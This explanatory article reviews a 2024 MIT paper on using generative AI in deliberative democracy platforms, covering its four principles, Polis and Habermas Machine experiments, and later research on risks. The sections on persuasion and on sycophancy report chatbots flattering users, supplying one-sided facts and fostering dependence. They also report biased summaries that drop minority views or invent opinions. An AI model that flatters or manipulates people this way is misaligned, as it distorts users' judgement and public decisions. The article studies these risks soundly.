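# "Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms": the 2024 MIT paper by Lily Tsai, Alex Pentland and colleagues

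## What is the paper, and what principles does it propose?

*Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, a 2024 paper by Tsai, Pentland and colleagues, is about websites and apps where large numbers of people discuss a public policy question and work towards a recommendation. When it came out, interest was growing in adding generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to these platforms. Tsai and colleagues wanted to help policymakers, technologists and the public judge which uses would strengthen democracy and which would damage it, so they proposed four principles and used them to review existing platforms.

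### How the paper came about

The paper began as a proposal for a small research grant. In July 2023 the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sally Kornbluth, and its provost, Cynthia Barnhart, asked the university's researchers for "impact papers" on generative AI that would offer roadmaps and policy recommendations. MIT received 75 proposals and funded 27, according to the MIT News article *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications*. Each winning team received between $50,000 and $70,000 to write a ten-page paper by 15 December. That left little time for new experiments, and Tsai and colleagues produced a framework and a survey of the field.

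Their proposal had a bolder title, "Direct Democracy and Generative AI". In a direct democracy, citizens decide on policies themselves instead of electing representatives to do it. The published paper is mostly about discussion and recommendations, and its introduction mentions collective decisions only as something that platforms lead to "in some cases". Pentland and Tsai spoke together at a conference a month after publication (*Creating New Models for a Better World with AI*, 2024), where Tsai was still asking whether digital tools could bring direct democracy to a whole nation without making it more polarised.

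The paper appeared as a preprint in late March 2024. Kornbluth (2024), in *AI Impact Papers*, called the early release of the whole collection an "unusual step" and justified it by how fast the field was moving. Selected MIT experts had read the preprints, but none of the papers had gone through formal peer review.

Lily Tsai is a political scientist who founded and directs the MIT Governance Lab (GOV/LAB). Nuole Chen, the lab's director of research, later compiled its *Generative AI & Democracy Mini Syllabus* (2025). Alex Pentland, of the MIT Media Lab, studies how people in large networks share information and make decisions. Alia Braley studies why citizens who value democracy may still abandon its rules. She and her co-authors attributed this partly to an exaggerated fear that the other side will break them first. José Ramón Enríquez researches how AI could make it easier to take part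 in public decisions, and describes this work in *Translational Research and Perspectives*. Anka Reuel is a computer scientist who specialises in AI governance.

### Deliberation, platforms and generative AI

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons, and may change their views, before anyone makes a decision. A city considering whether to close its high street to cars could poll residents to count those for and against. In a deliberation, a shopkeeper might explain when her deliveries arrive, and a father might describe the school crossing. Some listeners might then favour a closure that starts at ten in the morning, an option the poll didn't offer. Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere (2025), in *AI in Deliberative Democracy*, a study of the platforms that the MIT team had listed, add that good deliberation also requires people to listen to one another and treat counterarguments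 with respect.

A deliberative platform is software that lets many people deliberate at once. *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms* distinguishes it from an ordinary survey tool because the platform seeks out diverse views on a question and brings key comments back to the participants for further examination. Early platforms offered fairly simple features, such as open comments, upvotes and polls, and some supported participatory budgeting, in which residents help to decide how to spend public money. Others used machine learning to map opinion. The best-known example is Pol.is, which the Taiwanese project vTaiwan adopted. Participants vote on short statements, and the software groups people who voted alike, so that everyone can see where the groups differ and what they share.

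The Ash Center's *AI for Democracy Movements* (2026) defines generative AI as AI that creates new content, such as text or images, rather than only analysing what exists. The most relevant kind here is the large language model (LLM), which developers train on huge amounts of text so that it can summarise, translate, answer questions or draft a paragraph. On a platform that only sorts votes, every opinion on the screen is in a participant's own words. Once an LLM summarises the discussion or proposes a compromise, residents may be voting on sentences that none of them wrote, which is much of the reason a framework is needed.

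### What is wrong with the existing venues

Tsai and colleagues start by saying that Twitter, Facebook and Reddit have shaped the common idea of open debate, but that these "noisy, sprawling public squares" are very different from assemblies that meet to solve a problem. They cite Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, who compared discussing politics on Facebook to discussing it in a nightclub.

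The introduction does little to explain how online discussion came to resemble a loud nightclub. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors, is more useful on this. It points to the advertising business, because platforms that earn money from attention have a reason to promote whatever keeps people scrolling, and outrage does that well. Unlimited commenting lets a few people crowd out the rest, and reply buttons make it easy to start a fight. In her April 2024 talk, Tsai traced American polarisation partly to people turning away from local affairs towards national politics, with online platforms making the confrontations faster and more intense.

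The older venues are the town hall meeting and the open comment period, when a government invites written opinions on a planned regulation. Tsai and colleagues treat these gently in the 2024 introduction, noting that outreach to citizens goes along with higher trust in government and more cooperation. The causation could run either way, since a government that people already trust will find outreach easier. Tsai was blunter in her talk, saying that people no longer go to town meetings as they once did and do not enjoy them when they go. Enríquez and colleagues add that such meetings favour people who have free time and are confident speaking in public, and that people who write in during comment periods mostly state a view without engaging with anyone else's.

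Deliberative platforms compete with both. According to Tsai and colleagues, they "promote themselves" as able to achieve the goals of public consultation faster, at a larger scale, with less human bias and at lower cost. The introduction reports these claims without endorsing them. Some deserve suspicion even before any testing. A platform with less human bias can still have plenty of bias from its software, and in her talk Tsai named training data and the design of algorithms as sources of it. Speed is also not obviously a virtue in a process meant to let people think again.

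### The four principles

Tsai and colleagues ask how to make a platform democratic in itself and how to make it useful to the wider democracy, and they answer with their framework. A platform could succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a mayor could run a fair online consultation about the high street and then use the result to bypass the elected council.

Tsai and colleagues assume that any technology affecting the public should be transparent and accountable. They then set out four further principles as a minimum, and call technology that meets them "pro-democratic". They draw these principles from liberal, republican and democratic thought. Roughly, liberals stress individual rights, republicans (in the philosophical sense, not the American party) stress civic participation and freedom from domination, and democrats stress an equal say. Enríquez and colleagues redefined the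 principles in 2026, but those definitions do not apply to the 2024 text.

A platform must *preserve user agency and autonomy*. Its users should be able to form their own opinions and know what the software does with those opinions. In April 2024, Tsai gave the example of a chatbot that nudges people towards agreement merely by writing in a friendlier or more authoritative voice than theirs. Sorting comments can also affect agency. The existing platforms Assembl, Decidim and LiquidFeedback use AI to suggest how to group proposals by topic, and Östling and colleagues, citing the 2024 paper, say that these platforms preserve agency because a person can confirm the grouping. The high street platform would breach the principle if it quietly moved the shopkeeper's objection to the bottom of the page, because she would not know that it had happened and, even if she did, could not find out why.

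A platform must also *encourage mutual respect*. "Encourage" is weaker than "preserve", which is sensible because designers can make respect easier or harder, but only participants can give it. People can respect each other and still disagree about the cars, so a rise in agreement would be a poor measure of success. Östling and colleagues report from the paper that some platforms already scan comments for toxic language and flag it, which fits the principle. A platform that ranked comments by number of replies would breach it. If someone called the cyclists parasites and forty cyclists answered, the insult would become the first comment every new visitor read.

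The principle *promote fairness, equality and inclusion* combines several ideas. On a natural reading, inclusion is about who gets into the discussion, equality about whether each person then has the same chance to influence it, and fairness about whether the same rules apply to all. Automatic translation serves inclusion, and Östling and colleagues draw on the paper to list platforms that offer it, including Consider.it and Your Priorities. Tsai also wanted platforms to check that participants are real people who are entitled to take part, which she thought possible while keeping them anonymous. Without such a check, one resident could use automated accounts to pose as a few hundred people. A hypothetical AI summary shows how the principle could be breached. If 3,000 people commented on the high street and 40 of them were wheelchair users who need to park near the pharmacy, a half-page summary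 might leave out that need because so few people raised it. The council would then never hear about it, even though everyone was free to comment. Tsai called the protection of minority views "crucial".

Finally, a platform should *augment our capacities for active citizenship* "rather than diminish them". Citizens need to find things out, weigh arguments and make a case to others, and they get better at this with practice. Tsai warned in her talk that people who depend too much on AI may stop engaging critically with the issues and with other viewpoints. AI can also support these skills. According to Östling and colleagues' account of the paper, Assembl uses AI to suggest that a user give a reason for a comment, add an example or put the point in more general terms, but the user still has to do the thinking. A button that used a resident's profile to write her comment and cast her votes would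 deny her that practice.

That last case shows how active citizenship differs from agency. The resident may press the button freely, knowing exactly what it does and without being manipulated. But if most of the city does the same, the platform will host a lively exchange between copies of a language model while the residents learn nothing about one another. Active citizenship is perhaps the least familiar of the four principles and the easiest to forget. When Benjamin Daniel reported for MIT News in 2026 on a forum at the university, Tsai's list of the values that designers should know included agency, autonomy, political equality, mutual respect and inclusion, but not active citizenship.

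### When the principles conflict

Tsai and colleagues do not rank the principles in the sentence that states them, but a ranking would help designers when the principles conflict, as they can in moderation. Suppose a resident writes that the councillors behind a street closure are idiots who have never met a delivery driver. The comment contains an insult and a real objection. If the software deletes it, the councillors' supporters get a more civil discussion, but the resident loses his say and the point about deliveries is lost. Tsai warned of this danger, and also of what she called differential censorship, in which moderation silences some viewpoints more than others. A filter that mistakes one community's ordinary speech for abuse would violate equality as well as agency.

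Platforms have tried several compromises. Democracy Technologies' *The basic AI functionalities* describes the usual one, in which software flags a comment for a human administrator to review. This is better than automatic deletion, though in a city consultation the administrator may well work for the city. According to Östling and colleagues, the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform asks members of a small discussion group to confirm that something toxic happened before it acts. This lets participants decide, but they may call someone toxic simply for disagreeing with them. LiquidFeedback told the same researchers that it does not use AI for moderation because doing so would undermine verifiability and users' trust. A gentler option is to suggest a politer wording that the author can refuse, although some people will refuse it and their insults will stay up. In their 2026 paper, Enríquez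 and colleagues argue that AI that *enforces* norms risks paternalism, while AI that *enables* people to meet norms they already hold leaves the choice with them.

Equality and agency can conflict even without AI. Pol.is and deliberation.io, a platform that Pentland and others built later, limit how much each user can contribute and disable direct replies. The limits stop a few people from dominating, but they also restrict a resident who has read the traffic study and has several useful points to make. Without replies, nobody can answer her directly. That is a considerable loss for a process that consists of exchanging reasons, and whether it is worth accepting probably depends on how bad the shouting would otherwise be.

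Generative AI worsens a different conflict, between inclusion and active citizenship. Assembl has a chatbot that helps people write comments. Someone who left school early or is writing in a second language might not join the discussion without that help. But the more the chatbot writes, the less practice the person gets, and the harder it is to tell whose opinion has reached the council.

Political theorists knew of such tensions long before chatbots. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and Evans (2026) describe a "trilemma" in which strengthening broad participation, meaningful deliberation or political equality tends to weaken the others, and they explore whether AI could ease it. The four principles give designers and citizens words to describe the tradeoffs in a feature, but they don't resolve the trilemma, and someone still has to choose. In *Rediscovering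 the Pleasures of Pluralism*, a later chapter in The Digitalist Papers that refers back to the framework, Tsai and Pentland wrote that online spaces for democratic decisions need rigorous testing, and that public bodies should regulate them, run them, or both.

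## What does the paper say AI can do for public discussion, and does it work?

Tsai and colleagues reviewed 27 platforms, listed in the paper's second appendix. According to Östling and colleagues, all 27 let ordinary citizens deliberate online, have public institutions as clients and include some discussion. Many had adopted natural language processing, techniques for picking out topics, keywords or mood in a text, but very few had begun to add generative AI. "Many" may be an overstatement, since only six of the twelve platforms that later answered a survey by Östling and colleagues confirmed using any AI.

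"Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms" describes four uses of generative AI in public discussion: grouping and summarising comments, moderating discussion, helping people to write or translate, and finding or drafting points of agreement. The benefits it claims for them were mostly forecasts. Experiments have now tested parts of all four, though some used technology much simpler than a language model.

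### Grouping and summarising comments

If 3,000 people comment on closing a high street, nobody will read everything. Polis, as its developers spell Pol.is, avoids this problem through voting. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *Polis*. An organiser poses an open question and can add a few opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit missing points as new statements for others to vote on, and moderators can remove statements that are abusive or off topic.

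The software orders statements partly at random, but it is more likely to show those that many people agree with, that few people skip, that help tell participants apart, or that are new. By the published formula, a new statement with no votes is about twenty times as likely to come up next as one with fifteen, all else being equal.

The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, then compresses the columns into the two dimensions along which people differ most. The result is a map that places people who voted alike close together, and a clustering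 algorithm divides them into between two and five opinion groups.

None of this requires the software to process the meaning of a statement. Östling and colleagues say Polis uses a "neural network", but its developers describe older, simpler statistics with no natural language processing. That is why Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without changes.

Finally, Polis can rank statements by how much agreement they get across the groups. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement by dividing the number of agreements plus one by the number of votes plus two, which gives one half if nobody has voted. It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. Small and colleagues call the result "group-aware consensus".

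In an invented example, 100 residents vote on the high street and fall into groups of 80 and 20. They all vote on statement A, "close it to cars all day", and statement B, "close it from ten in the morning".

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Total | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 2 | 77 | 76/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| B | 56 | 15 | 71 | 57/82 × 16/22 ≈ 0.51 |

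A has more supporters, but B scores about four times as high because most people in both groups can accept it. Östling and colleagues report that Ask Parliament, LiquidFeedback and Your Priorities move the comments with the most support to the top, so the same votes would put A first on those platforms.

The Polis formula gives the group of 20 as much weight as the group of 80, so either can block a statement. This is a political choice, and someone who believes in majority rule could reasonably object to it. The formula also protects only people who form a group on the map. Wheelchair users who vote like their neighbours on everything except parking near the pharmacy would probably not form one.

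The best-known real case is from Taiwan in 2015, when vTaiwan used Polis to discuss whether Uber should be legal. Close to 2,000 people took part and submitted nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained. The participants split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it, but both strongly supported requiring liability insurance, and even taxi drivers tended to agree that Uber's arrival was a chance to improve transport generally. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this agreement. However, the two dimensions of the map captured only about 28% of the variation in the votes, so the map left out much of what people thought.

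Go Vocal, which appears in the MIT list under its former name, CitizenLab, does analyse the text. Its software groups ideas by keyword and location, so an official can see what people near a particular junction want. It also condenses many proposals into a shorter document with links to the originals. Those links matter more when an LLM writes the summary. Democracy Technologies points out that LLMs produce more coherent text than older tools but are less reliable, because the older tools always give the same output for the same input. Two officials who used an LLM to summarise the same comments could brief the council differently. The links help readers check a sentence in the summary, but not notice a comment that it left out.

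Written summaries have become more common since the MIT review. People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes*, a guide from an organisation that promotes citizen participation, lists ten platforms that offer them, including Assembl, Go Vocal and EngagementHQ from the MIT list. Models can also take in more text at once. When the Polis developers explored LLMs in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), limits on input length significantly affected the quality of the results. Tessler and Evans estimate that the largest limits grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. All 3,000 comments may now fit, but someone still has to check the summary. Tessler and Evans warn that this is already hard with 1,000 opinions, some of which the model may have made up.

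A platform can also leave comments unchanged and select a few for each person to read. Behrendt and colleagues tried this on adhocracy+, another platform on the MIT list, and described the results in *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024). They built one module that recommends comments based on whether the participant supports or opposes the proposal, and another that detects and highlights the most deliberative comments. Their panel study had 1,356 participants. Enríquez and colleagues report that the recommendations increased participation and improved users' opinion of the quality of the discussion, without making them feel less autonomous. They don't mention similar gains from the highlighting.

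This fairly directly supports one of the paper's suggestions, that platforms can bring key comments back to participants for a closer look. But the quality ratings came from users, who may simply have enjoyed a livelier page. Users' feeling of autonomy is also limited evidence that they had it, because people cannot easily tell which comments the software has passed over.

### Moderating a discussion

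Your Priorities, where people communicate mainly in writing, flags toxic comments for an administrator, as is usual. Moderation is harder on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, because participants talk by video in groups of about 8 to 15 with no moderator present. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how the platform moderates these discussions.

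Participants click a button to join a visible queue, and each gets 45 seconds to speak. Anyone who has been silent for about three minutes receives a private prompt, which may mention an argument from the briefing material that the group has hardly discussed. AI transcribes the discussion live, tracks which arguments have come up and estimates how toxic each contribution is. If the toxicity score is too high, a word filter is triggered, or one participant reports another for abuse, the system polls the rest of the group. It then passes the result to a human supervisor from the organising team, who decides whether to mute or block the speaker.

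More than 30,000 people used the Stanford platform between 2018 and 2025. Two randomised trials have compared it with human moderation. In Finland, Grönlund and colleagues assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by video call, or to use the platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. They add that the findings mostly held in Nepal, where the discussions were audio-only and technical problems were more common. The platform had 266 participants in Finland and 268 in Nepal.

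These trials offer some evidence that platforms can make deliberation cheaper and larger. A city that cannot afford to train fifty facilitators may be able to hold discussions without them. The trials are weaker evidence about mutual respect, because a shift in opinion does not measure civility. People who have agreed to a structured discussion probably say little that a toxicity filter would catch, so an open comment page would be a tougher test. It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the results, since the timer and the queue may account for most of them.

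Gelauff and colleagues are cautious about giving AI a larger role, and they require human involvement in most AI interventions during a live discussion. They see more promise in using generative AI beforehand to draft agendas that experts then check.

### Helping people to write and translate

Assembl's comment-writing chatbot runs on an LLM. Your Priorities translates text. It also transcribes videos, which could help residents who find speaking easier than writing. Such tools may well make deliberation more inclusive, but Östling and colleagues looked for solid evidence of this in the literature and from the platforms and found none. A good test would compare who turns up with and without the tools, because a translation button will not change much if only confident English speakers visit the page.

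The evidence is better for AI that helps people with wording. Argyle and colleagues (2023) studied discussions between political partisans in which an LLM suggested ways to rephrase messages. Enríquez and colleagues report that the suggestions improved mutual understanding and "democratic reciprocity", roughly a willingness to give opponents the same hearing one wants for oneself. Participants' views on policy did not shift.

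It is encouraging that the suggestions did not change people's opinions, because otherwise the tool would have been hard to distinguish from persuasion. The experiment used the kind of technology the paper was about, and it supports the hope expressed in the paper that generative AI can promote civil discourse. It does not show whether the effect would hold in a consultation with hundreds of people and a decision at the end. It also does not show whether people become better at disagreeing politely once the assistant is gone, which the principle of active citizenship would require.

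### Finding agreement, or drafting it

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that *discovers* agreement in what people have written from AI that *generates* a statement for them to agree on. They prefer discovery because generation risks replacing the participants' own deliberation.

Polis belongs on the discovery side. According to Östling and colleagues, the 2024 paper suggested that Polis's design could do a lot to reduce polarisation, partly because participants have to learn what others think when they vote on their comments. Small and colleagues had similar hopes for Polis's map, but acknowledged in 2021 that no study had examined how seeing it affected people's behaviour. They had also noticed that the full version put some audiences off.

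In 2025, Braley, a co-author of the 2024 paper, and her colleagues came closer to testing this by showing people accurate visualisations of how opinion was distributed. Enríquez and colleagues report that this significantly increased agreement across party lines and willingness to take collective action. They attribute this to the visualisations correcting partisans' tendency to overestimate how extreme their opponents are.

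The result supports the idea that a platform can reduce hostility without arguing for any position. It doesn't show that the platform needs generative AI, since a bar chart could give people the same information. The approach also depends on an accurate picture of public opinion, and a chart on an open platform shows only the opinions of the people who take part. If the most committed people on each side join first, even an accurate chart of participants could make the whole town look more divided than it is.

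Discovery is also limited by how participants word their statements. In the Uber case, opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Polis can find an acceptable wording only if a participant submits it, while an LLM can try dozens of wordings. In her April 2024 talk with Pentland, Tsai said that generative AI could speed up consensus by suggesting statements people were likely to accept.

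Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted a set of possible group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and the software combined these predictions using a ranked-choice voting rule to select the leading drafts. The participants then ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system produced revised statements, the group ranked them, and each person chose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

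Participants endorsed the AI's statements more strongly than those by human mediators and perceived the AI's as more impartial. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The first round of statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, and the revised statements gave the minority somewhat more. The team had trained the system with 2,110 people from a UK online research panel, and found similar results when they repeated the experiment with a demographically representative British sample.

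This is the strongest evidence for the paper's hope that AI feedback can help people's views converge. But a council that pasted its residents' comments into a chatbot might not get the same result. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most. Their small, specially trained model also predicted people's preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time.

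In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and Evans acknowledge that much remains untested, including how the system performs with large groups. They suggest that 1,000 residents could split into 100 tables of ten, with the system finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. The plan is sensible, but even its first step involves groups twice as large as any in the experiment. Optimising for approval in a large crowd might also produce short, bland statements that nobody objects to because they contain so little.

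The experiment was not designed to improve the information behind people's opinions either. Five people who were all wrong about the traffic figures could have endorsed a statement based on that error. Participants also communicated only through the machine. Tessler and Evans think people may be more candid this way because no one is judging them, but they accept that it could build less trust and empathy than a face-to-face conversation.

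The system also relies on people being sincere, which is easier when nothing depends on their answers. In a real consultation about the high street, a shopkeeper who could accept a ten o'clock closure might write that any closure would ruin her, hoping to shift the compromise in her favour. The software would treat that as her honest opinion.

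## What risks does the paper name, and what has later evidence shown?

Tsai and colleagues worried about several ways generative AI could damage a discussion while seeming to improve it. For example, everyone in a town might sign a bad compromise about the high street because the text read well, or because they saw it before they had made up their minds. In March 2024 these risks were mostly predictions. Researchers have since tested some of them, though rarely on a working deliberative platform.

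### Agreeing with the prose

According to Östling and colleagues, the paper warns that people may accept an AI-written consensus statement because its style is literate or agreeable, without really supporting it. Suppose residents post rough, conflicting comments about the high street, and a language model turns them into three calm sentences. One resident finds these more sensible than anything her neighbours have posted and clicks "agree". The council counts the click as support for a policy she has hardly thought about. This threatens agency because the style, rather than her own reasons, led her to agree.

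In the Habermas Machine experiment, people preferred the AI's group statements to those of human mediators. Either real agreement or good prose could explain that preference. The groups also ended up less divided, which looks like better evidence of agreement, but persuasive writing can also change people's views. In three experiments with 4,829 people in total, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*) found that reading a persuasive message from an LLM shifted attitudes on several policies, including divisive ones such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. According to Enríquez and colleagues, the messages were about as persuasive as those written by humans.

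The text doesn't need to be tailored to the reader to have this effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic LLM message with tailored messages and with messages that drew the reader into an exchange, and found neither clearly more persuasive than the generic one. A consensus statement is also a single text that everyone reads, so it could plausibly persuade in the same way. But the messages in these experiments argued for a side, which a consensus statement usually avoids, so the size of its effect may differ.

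An experiment could separate what a statement proposes from how it is written. Researchers would take the AI's proposal and a human mediator's proposal, and write each in both polished and plain language. Independent readers would check that the two versions of a proposal commit the town to the same thing. Participants would then see one version at random, without knowing where it came from. The results might look like these invented figures for the share who endorse each version:

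| | AI's proposal | Human mediator's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Polished wording | 75% | 60% |
| Plain wording | 71% | 56% |

Here the choice of proposal makes a difference of 15 percentage points and the wording only 4, so people mostly like what the AI proposed rather than how it was worded. If the 60 and the 71 were swapped, the wording would make a difference of 15 points and the proposal 4.

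Two additions would make the test stronger. Some participants could see a polished statement that the AI had written for a different group. If they endorsed it almost as readily as their own group's statement, the AI's success would probably be due more to inoffensive writing than to finding what the group shared. The researchers could also return a week later and ask everyone to choose between specific closing times. If people who endorsed "a balanced approach to access" rejected every timetable, their endorsement would show little agreement.

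Enríquez and colleagues suggest that platforms have people validate AI-written content, offer several options instead of one, and make AI assistance optional. These are sensible precautions, but options written by the same model may all be equally polished.

### Agreement that comes too early

Generative AI can also identify likely areas of agreement before a deliberation starts. Östling and colleagues report that Tsai and colleagues thought this could reduce disagreement and save time, but might unduly influence participants if they had no chance to develop their own opinions.

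If the city gives a model last year's survey, the model might predict that most people will accept a closure from ten o'clock. If the consultation page then opens with that proposal, the father who was going to think about the school crossing comments on a draft instead, and anyone who dislikes the draft seems to be objecting to a settled plan. When the votes favour ten o'clock, the prediction looks accurate, but the city cannot tell from the votes alone whether the model anticipated the town's opinion or helped to create it. The city could find out by hiding the prediction from a random half of participants and comparing the votes. A simpler precaution is to collect opinions before showing people the model's output, as the Habermas Machine did, although this protects only their initial opinions from its influence.

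In her April 2024 talk, Tsai also worried that faster consensus could reduce the emergence of new ideas and creative solutions. Software that looks for statements people will accept is likely to favour ideas they already know. For example, a resident might want a shared depot at the edge of town, from which electric carts would supply the shops. Few people would support the idea on the first day, because they would need time to ask questions. If the platform announces a consensus on the second day, she may never post it. The town would then lose an option, and its residents would have less practice in working out solutions, which is part of active citizenship.

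No experiment described here measures that loss directly. Östling and colleagues cite a 2023 study of vTaiwan by Moats and Tseng, who argued that its focus on votes over text, and its display of a few distinct groups, could make a conversation less lively and nuanced. They were writing about Polis, which didn't use a language model, so generative AI isn't the only possible cause. AI might even help. Enríquez and colleagues cite work by Braley and others on software that looks for neglected sides of a debate and suggests questions about them, which can broaden the conversation. The effect therefore depends largely on whether designers set the software to look for the nearest agreement or for what nobody has discussed yet.

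### Depending on an agreeable assistant

Tsai worries that people will come to depend on chatbots because they are convenient. For example, a resident might ask a chatbot to explain a traffic plan, then to list the arguments about it, and eventually to write her comment. Each step saves her time but gives her less reason to read her neighbours' comments, which is the clearest threat to active citizenship.

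Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they already believe or want to hear, could make it worse. Tsai did not mention sycophancy in her talk, but it has since become one of the better-studied problems with chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

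In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. People still preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

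The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, separated the facts the chatbots offered from their validation of the user. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Removing the flattery from a writing assistant that helps the shopkeeper draft her comment would therefore not be enough if it still gave her only the facts that supported her. User ratings would not reveal the problem, because the people it misled would probably rate it well.

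Outside politics, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study also included three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, described in the 2025 preprint, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model for eight rounds. Even a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. This is worrying because deliberation also requires people to concede a point sometimes, though a quarrel with a friend differs from a political dispute. The study's form of dependence is also different, since it concerns wanting to return to a flattering chatbot. Tsai's concern was closer to people losing the ability to argue without one, which would take months to study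 properly.

Rathje and colleagues instructed their chatbots to flatter or to disagree, and a platform can choose its own instructions. Enríquez and colleagues tested a chatbot that asked people to spell out their arguments and added no outside information. They report that it made extreme positions more moderate, and that its users felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. They also recommend adding some friction, so that people engage with a question before an AI-written conclusion is available. For example, a platform could ask a resident to write one reason of her own before it offers to help.

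### Uneven moderation

The differential censorship that Tsai warned about can begin with the text that developers use to train a filter. If that text includes little of one community's speech, the filter may misclassify a joke or a strong expression as abuse. The platform then removes more of that community's comments, some members stop taking part, and the council hears less from that community than from others. This harms both equality and agency, even if nobody intended it.

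Enríquez and colleagues report that newer moderation models judge context much better than older ones did. They also cite evidence that language models can lean politically, and that training mainly on English makes them perform worse in other languages. A filter may therefore make fewer mistakes overall while most of the remaining mistakes affect the same people. A city could test for this before a consultation by writing the same objection in the styles of different communities and comparing how often the filter removes each version.

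### Minority views in summaries and rankings

The best direct evidence on any of the paper's risks is about AI summaries. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, asked 3,000 people for their opinions on ten questions, on topics such as tipping and refugee policy. Another 4,500 people judged AI summaries of these opinions. The researchers used the judgments to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a particular person's opinion. They used this model to evaluate summaries by 18 LLMs.

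To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on US tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model was worse at representing the people who answered "yes". The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs but only about 0.02 for AI.

Zhu and colleagues then used software to find unusual opinions across all ten questions. On average, these scored 0.036 lower than the rest. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation. The 0.036 gap is about half the difference between the overall scores of the best and worst models, which was 0.07. It also varied little between models, from 0.031 to 0.040, even though they ranged from very small ones to GPT-5. Newer models may do better, but greater capability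 alone didn't remove the problem in this group.

The study has some weaknesses. Its automatic judge agreed only moderately with human ratings, people are often wrong about whether they are in a minority, and the random comparison doesn't show whether a human summariser would have done better. Some gap is expected, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will represent a typical participant better than an unusual one. But proportion may be the wrong standard. If 40 of 3,000 comments are about parking near the pharmacy, their proportional share of a 250-word summary is about three words. A council that wants to hear about that need has to ask for a summary that covers each distinct need, however few people mention it.

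The evidence that the order of comments biases summaries is less consistent. Zhu and colleagues tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found that how well the summaries represented a comment did not consistently rise or fall with its position in the list. However, their abstract lists bias from input order as a risk, and Enríquez and colleagues cite the study for it.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), by contrast, reports that speaking order affected how fully and accurately AI summaries covered each speaker in parliamentary debates. Coverage usually got worse after the start and recovered somewhat towards the end, a pattern that a test for a steady rise or fall could miss. Changing the prompt didn't significantly help, but having the software summarise parts of the debate and then combine the results reduced the bias. Speeches are also longer than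 survey comments, which may explain some of the difference in findings. To check for order effects, a city could summarise its comments several times, shuffling them each time, and look for points that appear in only some of the summaries.

A platform can bury a view through ranking alone. Östling and colleagues note the paper's concern that platforms often don't explain how they rank comments. They also report that Make.org moves comments with the most positive sentiment up the page, which puts a resident with a complaint at a disadvantage. Ranking also affects whether a process seems fair. Enríquez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and others in which people felt better represented when they read comments similar to their own before different ones. A platform could use this order to make people comfortable with disagreement, or to make an unfair process feel fair.

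Tsai and colleagues regard transparency as a basic requirement, and publishing the software's code is one way to provide it. Östling and colleagues found that 13 of the 27 platforms used open-source technology or planned to. Open code helps an expert who wants to examine the ranking rule, but the shopkeeper also needs a plain explanation on the page.

### Manipulation and proof of identity

Tsai also warned that outsiders could manipulate a discussion. Language models make this easier, because one person can now produce hundreds of comments in different voices. The persuasion experiments suggest that some of these comments would sway readers. Bai and colleagues' findings on written messages support this, as does research by Lin and others (2025), cited by Enríquez and colleagues, in which dialogues with AI changed voters' preferences. If AI is about as persuasive as a human author, it helps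 a manipulator mainly by producing more comments.

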